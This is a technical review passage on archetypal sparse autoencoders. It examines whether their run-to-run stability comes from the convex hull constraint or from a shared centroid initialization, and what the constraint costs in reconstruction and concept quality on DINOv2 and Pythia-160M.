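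A third measure, coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms in the same dictionary. The table gives all three for the DINOv2 dictionaries with 2,000 atoms:

| Method | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 128.0 | 371 | 0.560 |
| TopK SAE | 141.6 | 372 | 0.728 |
| L1 SAE | 86.8 | 363 | 0.838 |
| Semi-NMF | 5.38 | 186 | 0.999 |
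| RA-SAE | 5.89 | 310 | 0.973 |
| Convex NMF | 6.65 | 289 | 0.999 |

Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of structure, such as broad concepts that combine or contain narrower ones. But a single dominant direction would also lower it, whether that direction is a common mean or an axis along which atoms point both ways. Even standardized activations can have such an axis, since they may vary much more in some directions than in others. The effective rank suggests that the RA-SAE has one dominant direction. A dictionary with 17% of its squared length along one direction and the rest spread evenly over 330 others would have a stable rank of 5.9 and an effective rank of about 320, both close to the RA-SAE's values. The RA-SAE's atoms may therefore be spread almost as widely as those of a TopK SAE, apart from one strong direction. Semi-NMF has a similar stable rank but an effective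 rank of only 186, so its atoms are more concentrated overall.

The stable rank also limits how much a common component could have raised the matched cosine score. If all atoms have length one, the mean cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their average. This is no larger than the mean of the atoms' squared components along the direction of that average. That mean is largest along the strongest direction, where it equals one divided by the stable rank. The mean cosine between the RA-SAE's atoms is therefore at most 1/5.89, or 0.17, well below the 0.298 in the estimate above. With c = 0.17, the corrected score is 0.91 instead of 0.90. Explaining the whole gap would require c = 0.84, and therefore a stable rank below 1.2. For the TopK SAE, the mean cosine is at most 0.007, so a common component inflates its score by almost nothing.

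These limits assume that the atoms have equal lengths, as does the definition of coherence in *Archetypal SAE*. The Kempner Institute's guide also describes the atoms as lying at the same distance from the origin, set by the trainable multiplier. If the lengths in the experiment varied, the limits are only approximate.

In the table, the three methods with a stable rank below 7 are also the three with a matched cosine score above 0.92. The dominant direction can account for only about 0.015 of the RA-SAE's score, so it explains little of that method's agreement between runs. By Proposition E.3, the rank of an archetypal dictionary cannot exceed the rank of the data. This does not explain the low stable rank. If the data span all d dimensions, the same limit applies to every dictionary, since no matrix with d columns can have a rank above d.

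High coherence is harder to present as an advantage. Fel and colleagues say in their appendix that low coherence is desirable and that high coherence suggests several atoms encode nearly the same feature. The RA-SAE's coherence of 0.973 means that its two most similar atoms are only 13° apart. A shared direction can't explain this similarity, because removing a component of 0.17 from both atoms lowers their cosine only to 0.967.

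Coherence depends only on the closest of about two million pairs of atoms, however, so one near-duplicate is enough to make it high. For a larger archetypal SAE with 16,000 atoms, Fel and colleagues report low correlation between atoms, which suggests that near-duplicates were rare there. If they were common in the dictionary with 2,000 atoms, the matched cosine score would penalize mismatches less, since an atom paired with the counterpart of its near-duplicate would still score almost as high.

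Anyone with the trained dictionaries could check most of this without further training. If the strong direction is a common mean, subtracting the average atom from each dictionary should sharply raise the stable rank. Recalculating the matched cosine score at the same time would replace the estimate of 0.90 with a measurement. A histogram of each atom's similarity to its closest neighbour in the same dictionary would show how common near-duplicates are.

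## Whether the constraint or a shared starting point produces the agreement

Fel and colleagues attribute the high agreement between archetypal runs to the convex hull constraint. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the runs agree because they start from the same decoder. Their experiments on two small data sets support this, because runs of an ordinary TopK SAE that start from the k-means centroids agree with each other even more than archetypal runs do. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison on ImageNet, where the RA-SAE scored 0.927.

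### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung call two runs stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training. Runs stabilize if they start from different dictionaries and become more alike during training. A score calculated only at the end cannot distinguish stability from stabilization.

Suppose training adjusts a single number x to minimise (x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. Two runs that start at 0.5 both end at 1, but a run that starts at −0.5 ends at −1. If the loss is (x − 1)² instead, runs end at 1 from any starting point. Someone who always starts at 0.5 would see the runs agree under either loss, and couldn't tell from that which loss has only one minimum.

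Researchers use agreement between runs as evidence that an atom reflects the network. When runs from unrelated starting points arrive at the same atom, something in the data or the training objective must have led them there. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the runs began with that atom.

### The argument from the shared decoder

The critique of the published scores has four steps:

1. The archetypal runs all use the same centroids C.
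2. W starts as an identity matrix and the offsets start at zero, so every run begins with the same atoms in the same order.
3. The matched cosine score compares only the decoders, so it is a perfect 1 before training begins.
4. A high score after training may therefore mean only that the atoms stayed near their common start, or moved away from it in similar ways. It does not show that different dictionaries converged.

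The TopK runs had no such advantage, since each began with its own random atoms. The comparison between the two methods therefore changed both the constraint and the starting point. Brzozowski and Chung also point out that Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, varied the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. According to Brzozowski and Chung, the archetypal runs varied the data order but kept the initial decoder fixed.

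The published code confirms step 2 and the definition of the score confirms step 3, but step 1 is less certain for the ImageNet runs. Fel and colleagues report changing only the random seed and do not say whether they repeated k-means for each run. In the Kempner Institute's library, the user supplies the reference points and so decides whether runs share them. Brzozowski and Chung note that k-means gives the same centroids for the same data and seed, but a new seed could change them.

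If each run had its own centroids, the initial dictionaries would have differed greatly. With 2,000 atoms and 32,000 centroids, the code initializes the dictionary with the first 2,000 centroids in the list, and a new k-means run would generally list its clusters in a different order. Even if the centroids were the same, two random selections of 2,000 would share only about 125. Brzozowski and Chung state that they used one set of centroids for all seeds, but Fel and colleagues say only that they clustered the whole data set and kept C fixed during training.

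### Training from different starting points

To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and compared the two dictionaries in each pair every 100 steps. The activations came from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) after layer 6. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms and a K of 20. They trained each one on 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. For the archetypal SAEs, they computed 4,096 centroids from 500,000 tokens and set δ to 1. They centred the activations throughout.

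They measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, then averaged over the atoms. This is quicker than finding the best one-to-one pairing at every check.

| SAE | Starting decoder | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | different random atoms | high | about 0.17 |
| Archetypal | same centroids, different random W and offsets | about 0.88 | about 0.35 |
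| Archetypal | same centroids, identity W | 0 | about 0 |

When they started apart, both TopK and archetypal runs moved closer together, but the TopK runs ended about half as far apart as the archetypal ones. If the constraint caused the convergence, the archetypal runs should have ended at least as close together as the TopK runs. Brzozowski and Chung call this reversal decisive and conclude that the constraint impedes stabilization in this setting.

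They describe the archetypal SAE as converging at roughly half the rate of the TopK SAE, which is true only if "rate" means the proportional rate of decline. Two unrelated sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions are about 0.87 apart on this measure, so the distance probably fell by about 0.70 in the TopK runs and by 0.53, or three quarters as much, in the archetypal runs.

A more serious problem is that random weights may be a bad way to start an archetypal SAE. The usual identity matrix places each atom on a centroid, near many activations. If a random row of W spreads its weight over thousands of centroids, they largely cancel after centring, and the atom starts near the middle of the hull. The averages in the two runs would then be almost the same point. But the runs started about as far apart as random directions, so the random offsets probably determined most of the initial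 directions, unless the rows of W were sparse. Brzozowski and Chung do not specify how they drew W or the offsets.

Atoms near the middle of the hull are short, so small changes in their weights can change their direction a lot. The learning rate may make this worse. The experiment used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003, and Adam can move each parameter by roughly that amount in one step. The weights in a dense row of 4,096 average 0.00024, so one full-sized step can change a weight by more than its own size. A coordinate of a free atom of length one is typically about 0.036, which is 120 times the step size. A learning rate that suits the free decoder may therefore be too high for W.

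Shuffling the rows of C before each run would vary the starting point without this handicap, provided C contains many more centroids than there are atoms. Each run's atoms would then start on a different set of centroids, and the hull would stay the same. This would not work with the settings in the trajectory experiment, which had exactly as many centroids as atoms, so shuffling would only reorder the dictionary.

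### Starting an ordinary SAE from the centroids

In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same starting point as an archetypal one. They used the public notebook for archetypal SAEs and its DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, and trained for 20 passes over the data. They repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The table gives the Hungarian distance, which is one minus the matched cosine score, so lower values mean closer agreement.

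| Decoder | Starting atoms | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | random, different in each run | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | centroids, the same in each run | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Free | centroids, the same in each run | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Giving the free decoder a shared start cut the distance by 0.365 on DINOv2 and 0.088 on Pythia-160M. Switching to the archetypal decoder then raised it by 0.175 on DINOv2 and 0.058 on Pythia-160M. In these experiments, the shared start more than accounts for the archetypal SAE's advantage over the ordinary one, and the constraint reduces that advantage.

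Brzozowski and Chung also trained an archetypal SAE with the constraint disabled, and its results match the last row of the table exactly. Disabling the constraint freezes W and removes the limit on the offsets, which leaves a single trainable matrix that starts at C. An ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids has the same trainable matrix with the same initial values. With the same seeds, both programs perform the same calculations and must give the same results, as Brzozowski and Chung note. The match is a useful check on the code, but it adds no independent support because it is one experiment reported twice.

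The ablation changes more than the constraint. In an archetypal SAE, the optimizer adjusts weights on centroids, whereas in the ablated version it adjusts the atoms' coordinates directly. The two can train differently even when both can reach the same dictionaries. To separate these effects, one could keep D = WC but allow negative weights with any sum. If the distance then fell from 0.243 to near 0.068, the restriction on the weights would be responsible. If it stayed near 0.243, the cause would be the use of weights on centroids, perhaps combined with an unsuitable learning rate.

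A result in *Archetypal SAE* is also consistent with a shared starting point producing the agreement. By varying δ, Fel and colleagues could relax the constraint enough to match the reconstruction of a free TopK SAE while keeping what they call excellent stability. If the hull produced the agreement, we might expect agreement to fall as atoms became freer to leave it, whereas a shared starting point would remain for any δ. This evidence is only suggestive, because W still confined most of each atom to the hull.

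The table has no result for archetypal SAEs with different starting atoms. The trajectory experiment tests this case on Pythia-160M, but with a different measure and different training data. No one has reported such a test on DINOv2 or any other vision model, the kind of model for which Fel and colleagues developed archetypal SAEs.

### Did the archetypal runs stay where they started?

In the trajectory experiment, the distance between archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at zero for 50 million tokens. In the ablation experiment, archetypal runs that also shared a start ended 0.243 apart on DINOv2 and 0.170 apart on Pythia-160M. Brzozowski and Chung do not explain the difference.

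The difference between the two measures is unlikely to account for it. A nearest-neighbour distance is never larger than the Hungarian distance for the same pair of dictionaries, because several atoms may share a neighbour, but the gap is usually small. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both ways of matching on SAEs trained on GPT-2, an older language model. The two methods matched almost exactly the same atoms, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. A large gap would require many near-duplicate atoms, so that every atom had a close neighbour in the other dictionary but there were too few neighbours for a one-to-one pairing.

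The experiments also used different text and training schedules, which might have moved the atoms by different amounts. However, a distance of almost exactly zero after 50 million tokens would be surprising if the two runs had different encoders, because the encoder affects the gradient of every atom and even small differences should build up over about 24,000 steps. The two runs in the trajectory experiment may have shared their encoder weights and batch order as well as their decoder, which would make them the same calculation apart from rounding. The paper does not give enough detail about the seeds to confirm this.

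Brzozowski and Chung argue that the distance is small by design, because each atom can drift by at most δ from the centroids, so two runs can end at most 2δ apart. That bound holds only if W has the same value in both runs. In the published code, W is trainable, and an atom can move from its first centroid to any other point in the hull without using its offset. Two atoms that both started at the pin (4, 1) in the earlier examples could end at (4, 1) and (1, 4), which are 4.2 apart, even with δ = 0.

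The bound also applies to Euclidean distance, whereas the experiments report cosine distance. If W stayed fixed and a centroid had length L, greater than δ, the offsets in the two runs could turn the atom in opposite directions, giving a cosine distance of up to 2(δ/L)². For δ = 1 and L = 10, this is only 0.02. The average on Pythia-160M with δ = 1 was 0.170, so either the centroids had a typical length of 3.4 or less, or W changed substantially during training.

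The ablation results therefore contradict the simplest version of the critique, that training just preserves the initial agreement. On Pythia-160M, the archetypal runs started from the same point but ended almost as far apart as TopK runs that began with unrelated atoms (0.170 against 0.200). Training removed most of the advantage of the shared start. This makes the constraint look worse as a source of stability, but it also means that the line at zero poorly represents how archetypal SAEs behave in general.

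Brzozowski and Chung report the distance between runs but not how far each dictionary moved from the centroids, so we cannot tell why free atoms that start on centroids agree. If these atoms barely move, their distance of 0.068 mostly reflects the starting point. If they move a long way and still agree, they reached similar solutions despite different encoders and batches, which is a modest form of convergence.

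### How far the small experiments reach

The vision experiment covers one class of images, and both language experiments use the same layer of the same small model. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge these limits and add that they did not try other hyperparameters and that longer training could change the order of the results. They compare a single pair of runs for each condition and give no error bars. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.433 and 0.068, but it could contribute to the gap between 0.200 and 0.170.

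Their archetypal SAE on DINOv2 was much less stable than the published one (0.757 against 0.927), although the TopK scores were close. Some difference between the set-ups therefore affected the archetypal SAE in particular. Centring, the scale of the activations relative to δ, the number of centroids or the amount of training might each be partly responsible. Because the experiment did not reproduce the high score, it can show that a shared start is enough to create agreement on its own data, but not that a shared start created the agreement on ImageNet.

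The amount of training matters especially, because atoms have more time to leave their starting points in a longer run. The ImageNet runs on DINOv2 processed about 250 times as many activations as the trajectory experiment. A shared start might have had little influence by the end of such a run. Or it might have determined early which of many solutions the run would reach, in which case further training would not remove its effect.

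The constraint also has less room to help on Pythia-160M, where TopK runs from random starts already had a matched cosine score of 0.800. Ordinary SAEs on language models can be quite repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds, and the average atom had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. A constraint that narrows the choice of solutions might be more useful on DINOv2, where TopK scores are lower, but the only experiment with different archetypal starting points used Pythia-160M.

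The most informative next experiment would be to train a free TopK SAE on ImageNet from the same centroids as the RA-SAE, with the published settings. A score above 0.9 would mean that the shared start is enough to explain the original result, while a score near 0.54 would mean that the critique does not hold for that result. The experiment needs no new method, since Brzozowski and Chung have published code for the smaller version.

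### Reproducibility without convergence

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of October 2026. Their best defence is that the archetypal runs were not identical. Brzozowski and Chung confirm in a footnote that the encoder weights varied between seeds. Different encoders initially select different atoms for each activation, so each dictionary receives different gradients. The final agreement therefore shows that the method tolerates changes to the encoder and to the order of the data, but not that it tolerates changes to the initial decoder.

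A defender could add that the starting point is part of the method. PCA gives the same components every time because it has no random start, and nobody considers that a fault. If a laboratory publishes its centroids with its code, another laboratory can rebuild nearly the same dictionary and reuse the labels. This helps anyone comparing two experiments or maintaining a list of labelled atoms, even if random starts would have produced different dictionaries.

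This is a good argument for starting from centroids, but not for the hull constraint. A free decoder that starts from the same centroids has the same practical advantage, and in both of Brzozowski and Chung's settings its runs agreed more closely than the archetypal SAE's. It also reconstructed the activations better. Someone who only wants repeatable labels could get the same dictionary each time from any SAE by fixing every random seed, as long as the software is deterministic.

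The comparison with PCA is also limited, because PCA's best solution is unique apart from ties and changes of sign, so any correct algorithm will find it. The centroids come from k-means, which has many local minima, and a different set might lead an SAE to a different dictionary. Repeatability would then depend on everyone using the same file of centroids. This objection would be much weaker if separate runs of k-means on separate samples of the data led to nearly the same atoms.

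A shared starting point can also come with evidence that its atoms recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining atom reappeared across runs. They used the 16,384 most frequently recurring atoms as the initial dictionary for a new SAE, then trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its atoms recurred more often on average. The initial atoms had already appeared in runs with different starting points, so there was evidence of their recurrence before the new SAE was trained. K-means centroids come from the data, but they lack this evidence of recurrence.

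Brzozowski and Chung criticize only the claim about stability. They accept that the hull limits the length of atoms and gives them a clear geometric meaning, as combinations of representative data points. They leave open whether the constraint has other benefits.

### A competing method from the critics

The critics also propose their own way to make SAEs more stable. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the relationship between the encoder and the decoder instead of the position of the atoms. In an ordinary SAE, each atom has a matching row of encoder weights, and training adjusts the two separately. Aligned training requires the dot product of each atom and its encoder row to equal 1. If we ignore biases and competition between atoms, an activation identical to an atom then receives a code of 1 for that atom, which reproduces the activation.

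The method starts from an unconstrained row and adds whatever multiple of the atom makes the row's dot product with the atom equal to 1. For example, the atom (0.6, 0.8) and the unconstrained row (1, 0) have a dot product of 0.6. Adding 0.4 times the atom to the row gives (1.24, 0.32), whose dot product with the atom is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1. The atom can still point in any direction.

Brzozowski and Chung compared aligned and ordinary TopK SAEs with about 65,000 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Throughout training, separately trained aligned SAEs had dictionaries closer to each other than ordinary SAEs did. They attribute this to alignment removing a degree of freedom that otherwise lets different seeds reach different but equally good dictionaries. Aligned training also reduced dead atoms to near zero, which could explain part of the improvement.

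*Aligned Training* calls the stability of archetypal SAEs an artifact of shared initialization. The ablation paper limits that claim to "our setting", and the experiments support only this narrower version. The existence of a competing method does not make the ablations wrong, and the code is public. Neither paper compares aligned training with an archetypal SAE or with a free decoder that starts from centroids, so the evidence does not establish which of the three gives the most repeatable dictionaries.

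## What the constraint costs in reconstruction

On vision models, an archetypal SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. On the small language model Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung measured a much larger drop in reconstruction quality. The hull constraint itself probably doesn't cause that drop, because on centred data it allows every reconstruction that a free decoder could achieve.

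### Why a constraint can lower R²

A free decoder can represent every dictionary that a confined decoder can, so the constraint can only raise the lowest attainable training error or leave it unchanged.

The constraint leaves the best attainable error unchanged if the best unconstrained dictionary already satisfies it, perhaps after rescaling. By the earlier proof, this is always true for centred data whose centroids span the space. On uncentred data, the best unconstrained atoms may point outside the data's cone, and then the constraint raises the best attainable error.

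However, training rarely reaches the lowest possible error, so the constraint may raise a trained model's error by more or less than this comparison suggests. A confined SAE could end with a lower error than a free one if the constraint kept it out of a poor local minimum. It could also end with a higher error than the constraint requires, because weights on centroids are harder to train than the coordinates of an atom.

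### A small loss on ImageNet

Fel and colleagues report these results for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and 90% sparsity:

| Method | R² | Unexplained variance | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.8992 | 10.1% | 0% |
| TopK SAE | 0.8952 | 10.5% | 0% |
| RA-SAE | 0.8934 | 10.7% | 2% |
| L1 SAE | 0.8394 | 16.1% | 0% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.6743 | 32.6% | 6.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.5548 | 44.5% | 3.1% |

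The TopK SAE is the fairest baseline because the RA-SAE used the same sparsity rule. The RA-SAE left 1.7% more variance unexplained than the TopK SAE and 5.8% more than the JumpReLU SAE. There is only one score per method, so the difference of 0.0018 from the TopK SAE could be due to chance. About 40 of the RA-SAE's atoms were dead, which left it slightly fewer for reconstruction.

Convex NMF also confines its atoms to the hull, but it left four times as much variance unexplained as the RA-SAE, so the hull constraint is not the main reason Convex NMF fit poorly. Semi-NMF, whose atoms are unconstrained, also fit poorly. Fel and colleagues controlled the sparsity of both NMF methods with an L1 penalty, which makes codes smaller than the best fit requires.

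In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) show how much this shrinkage can matter. They trained dictionaries on the image model CLIP with an L1 penalty, then recalculated the chosen codes without the penalty. This raised R² from 0.87 to 0.92 at the same sparsity. That gain is many times larger than the gap between the RA-SAE and the TopK SAE, so measuring the hull's effect on R² requires comparing models that use the same sparsity rule.

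### How δ affects the loss

Fel and colleagues introduced the relaxation because the strict A-SAE reconstructs the data less accurately. With enough relaxation, the reconstruction error fell to about that of an unconstrained TopK SAE. Their results table gives R² only for the relaxed version, so the strict version's loss in accuracy is harder to quantify.

The three pins from the earlier examples show how the relaxation can help on uncentred data. When k-means merges the pins at (4, 1) and (3, 3), the nearest available atom to the first pin is their centroid, (3.5, 2). If an SAE may use only one atom for this pin, the smallest squared error depends on δ as follows:

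| δ | Smallest squared error at (4, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0 |

Fel and colleagues explain the loss similarly, saying that perfect reconstruction requires the extreme points of the data, which k-means averages away. Those points are required in archetypal analysis, where the codes sum to one, but not in an SAE on centred data. If Fel and colleagues standardized their activations as they describe, the strict version's loss of accuracy must have arisen in training.

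The relaxation may help there too, because an offset can make small corrections that would otherwise require coordinated changes to thousands of weights. But with δ = 1, an atom as long as a typical standardized activation can turn by only about 2°. If such an atom were 30° from an activation, turning 2° toward it would reduce the unexplained part of the activation's squared length from 25% to 22%. The atoms would have to be much shorter than the activations for δ = 1 to close a large gap.

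A larger δ should eventually reduce agreement between runs, since each run can learn different offsets. With a large enough δ, the offsets alone could form any dictionary of unit-length atoms, so the constraint would have no effect.

### A larger loss on Pythia-160M

Brzozowski and Chung measured R² in the same ablation experiments that separated the constraint from the shared starting point:

| Decoder and starting atoms | DINOv2 R² | DINOv2 unexplained | Pythia-160M R² | Pythia-160M unexplained |
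|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, random | 0.573 | 42.7% | 0.937 | 6.3% |
| Free, centroids | 0.570 | 43.0% | 0.914 | 8.6% |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.542 | 45.8% | 0.758 | 24.2% |

On Pythia-160M, the archetypal SAE left about 3.8 times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE with a random start. Starting an unconstrained decoder from the centroids lowered R² by only 0.023, and switching to the archetypal decoder lowered it by a further 0.156.

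On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE left only 7% more variance unexplained than the TopK SAE with a random start. This gap is larger than the 1.7% on ImageNet, but the two vision results are fairly close. Only the language model showed a large loss in reconstruction.

All three SAEs reconstructed the rabbit images far worse than Fel and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed ImageNet. One possible reason is that images of a single class vary less, so the same absolute error gives a lower R². The experiments may also have differed in the number of active atoms and the amount of training, so comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than comparisons between them.

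Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the hull constraint worsens reconstruction, and they argue that any restriction will probably do so unless it suits the data. They describe their results as consistent with a loss that Fel and colleagues acknowledge. However, Fel and colleagues claim that the relaxed version matches ordinary SAEs in reconstruction, and concede mainly that centroids lose some coverage of the data's extremes.

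Brzozowski and Chung centred the Pythia-160M activations, so a relaxed archetypal decoder could in principle have represented the same directions as the free one. The argument about restrictions therefore does not explain their result. The decoder could represent a suitable dictionary, but training did not find it. This is still a drawback for anyone who uses the method, but better training might reduce it, which would be impossible if the hull excluded the directions.

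### What might explain the difference

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither varies the relevant factors one at a time on a language model, so the explanations below are conjectures.

Brzozowski and Chung trained on far fewer activations than Fel and colleagues did, so their archetypal SAE may still have been improving when training ended. The free decoder reached an R² of 0.914 from the same centroids, so the archetypal decoder was either learning more slowly or had stopped improving. A plot of R² during training would help show which.

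The optimizer could cause either problem. If an atom starts on one of 4,096 centroids and Adam uses a learning rate of 0.0003, the values Brzozowski and Chung list for their trajectory experiment, one full-sized step raises roughly half the zero weights by 0.0003 each, about 0.6 in total. After the code divides the row by its sum, the original centroid keeps only about 62% of the weight. On centred data the other centroids largely cancel, so the atom suddenly shortens. Raising the learning rate gradually, as Brzozowski and Chung did in that experiment, would spread the change over more steps. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect grows with the number of centroids, and Fel and colleagues used 32,000 without a large loss. They may have used a lower learning rate.

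Brzozowski and Chung's trajectory experiment used an eighth as many centroids as the ImageNet runs, and they do not report the number for the ablation. Fewer centroids usually make the hull smaller and some atoms shorter, which might lead a TopK SAE to select the wrong atoms.

Because Brzozowski and Chung did not rescale their activations, the same δ could impose a much tighter or looser constraint than on ImageNet. Repeating the Pythia-160M run with several values of δ, each expressed as a fraction of the average centroid length, would test this.

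On uncentred data, the centroids share a component that may help to reconstruct every activation. Centring removes it, so the atoms must represent deviations from the mean in every direction. Brzozowski and Chung's code includes one notebook with centring and one without, so a reader could compare the two, at least on the rabbit images.

**Massive activations.** In language models, a few tokens produce activations ten to a hundred times as long as any others. Because R² adds up squared errors, these tokens can strongly affect it. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that they accounted for essentially all of the SAE's reconstruction error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, a larger model. On Pythia-160M, however, leaving out such tokens changed the explained share by less than 0.03 for ordinary SAEs. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.179 unless archetypal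 SAEs handle them much worse.

If k-means gives the massive activations their own centroid, a small weight on it can dominate an atom. For example, if most centroids have a length of 10 and this one has a length of 1,000, a weight of 0.01 adds a vector of length 10 to the atom. Even small errors in that weight would therefore change the atom's direction considerably. Removing the massive activations before clustering would show whether this matters.

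A further test would show how much of the reconstruction error comes from the dictionary and how much from the encoder. Choi and colleagues kept trained dictionaries fixed and recalculated the best codes for each input. On artificial data with 3,072 true directions, this raised the R² of a TopK SAE from 0.812 to 0.920, so the encoder had caused much of the error. If the same procedure brought the archetypal SAE on Pythia-160M close to 0.9, its atoms would be adequate and the problem would lie in its encoder.

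### Other attempts on language models

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text activations. They could not get competitive reconstruction and left the method out of their quantitative comparison, noting that Fel and colleagues had evaluated it on vision models. They don't report R², δ or the number of centroids, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they tuned it. Still, two groups have now found poor reconstruction on text. In Zhang and colleagues' archetypal SAE on Pythia-160M, a single atom had the largest code for every word in a family, which might be another sign of the same training problem.

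These reports suggest that the near-equal R² on DINOv2 may not carry over to a language model. They are not strong evidence that the constraint is unsuitable for language, because the groups may have relied on the same public code and run into the same unsuitable defaults.

Choi and colleagues point out that studies of consistency, including the one by Fel and colleagues, differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training, which makes their results hard to compare. They compared six kinds of SAE under matched conditions on DINOv2, CLIP, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, but did not include an archetypal SAE. Adding one would give a much better estimate of how much the constraint worsens reconstruction.

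Instead of using an encoder, their own method optimizes the codes separately for each activation. On Pythia-160M, with 12,288 atoms, it reached an R² of 0.93 and a matched cosine score of 0.81. Averaged over all their settings, its score was 17.6% higher than the average of the six SAEs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them, with similar reconstruction. The method takes more computation, but it shows that dictionaries can agree fairly well without confining their atoms or losing much R².

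Other ways of increasing agreement do reduce R². Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs became more stable but explained less variance when they lowered K or changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. Their dictionaries of pooled atoms mostly avoided this trade-off, but further training moved some atoms towards directions that recurred less often across runs. Some unstable directions seem to lower the reconstruction loss, so a method that suppresses them may have to accept slightly less accurate reconstruction.

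### What R² leaves out

R² measures how close the reconstructions are to the activations, not how the network behaves when the reconstructions replace them. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. An SAE that reconstructs the first direction perfectly and omits the second has an R² of 0.99. If the next layer depends mainly on the second direction, the network's output could still change completely.

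Researchers can measure how much reconstruction error harms a model by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions and running the rest of the network. For a language model, they record how much the next-token loss rises. Gerasimov and colleagues used this test to measure the effect of removing groups of atoms. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Brzozowski and Chung report the test for archetypal SAEs, so we don't know whether an R² of 0.758 on Pythia-160M would badly damage the model's predictions, or whether the small loss in reconstruction quality on DINOv2 is harmless.

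Results for other SAEs suggest that reconstruction error is a useful but imperfect guide to how an SAE affects the model's predictions. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) changes the encoder's non-linear step and tests the change on 51 existing SAEs for Pythia-160M. The change lowered reconstruction error for 47 of them. On two measures of the effect on the model's predictions, it did better in only 69 of 102 comparisons, with 23 ties and 10 losses.

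An average over all activations can also hide where the errors are. For a larger archetypal SAE on DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that the error was even across tokens except for the CLS token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image, where it was highest. Each image has one CLS token and about 200 others, so reconstructing the CLS token poorly barely affects R², even though classifiers often rely on it. They do not give the same breakdown for a TopK SAE, so the constraint may not be the cause of the higher CLS error.

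Rare features affect R² even less. In the earlier example, a feature added 10 units to 100 of the 250 million DINOv2 activations. If the activations are standardized, losing that feature entirely lowers R² by about 0.00000005. The RA-SAE's R² therefore cannot show whether averaging the data into centroids removed rare concepts.

R² also doesn't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions. On Choi and colleagues' artificial data with about 9,000 true directions, an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE had similar R² values (0.434 and 0.403), but the L1 SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.777 with the true directions, compared with 0.227 for the TopK SAE's.

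## Whether the atoms are more meaningful

Fel and colleagues also report that archetypal SAEs find better concepts than ordinary SAEs do. Their atoms lie closer to real activations, align better with the directions a classifier uses and separate known objects more reliably. Much of this closeness comes from how the method builds its atoms. The other two results are stronger evidence, but no experiment included a free decoder started from the centroids, so the starting point could again be responsible.

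### Closeness to real activations

The out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how far a dictionary is from the data. For each atom, Fel and colleagues find the activation with the highest cosine similarity. They average these cosines over all atoms and subtract the result from one. A score of 0 means that every atom points in exactly the same direction as some activation. These are the scores for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms:

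| Method | OOD score |
|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.551 |
| L1 SAE | 0.451 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 0.060 |

The TopK SAE's score corresponds to an average cosine of 0.449. Its atoms are still much closer to the data than random directions would be. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 250 million random activations would have a cosine of about 0.21, which gives a score of 0.79.

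Only the two methods that keep their atoms in or near the hull score below 0.1. Fel and colleagues offer Proposition E.4 as an explanation. It assumes that every activation has length one and that the activations combined in any one atom are all perpendicular to one another. The OOD score of atom i is then at most one minus its largest weight:

OOD(dᵢ) ≤ 1 − maxⱼ wᵢⱼ.

The proof starts from the dot product of the atom with activation j. The other activations in the atom are perpendicular to activation j and contribute nothing, so the dot product is wᵢⱼ. Dividing by the atom's length gives the cosine, which is at least wᵢⱼ because that length is at most one.

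The assumption doesn't fit atoms built from centroids, because a centroid averages thousands of similar activations, but at most 768 activations of width 768 can be perpendicular to one another. Even if the assumption held, the bound would barely limit the score. An atom at the centroid of 7,800 activations weights each by 1/7,800, so its score is at most 0.9999. The proposition also leaves out the offsets that an RA-SAE adds.

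A more useful bound holds even when the activations aren't perpendicular. Suppose again that every activation has length one. If we average the atom's dot products with the activations it combines, using the atom's own weights, we get the atom's squared length. At least one of these dot products must be as large as the average. Dividing it by the atom's length gives the cosine between that activation and the atom, which is therefore at least the atom's length. So the OOD score is at most one minus the atom's length.

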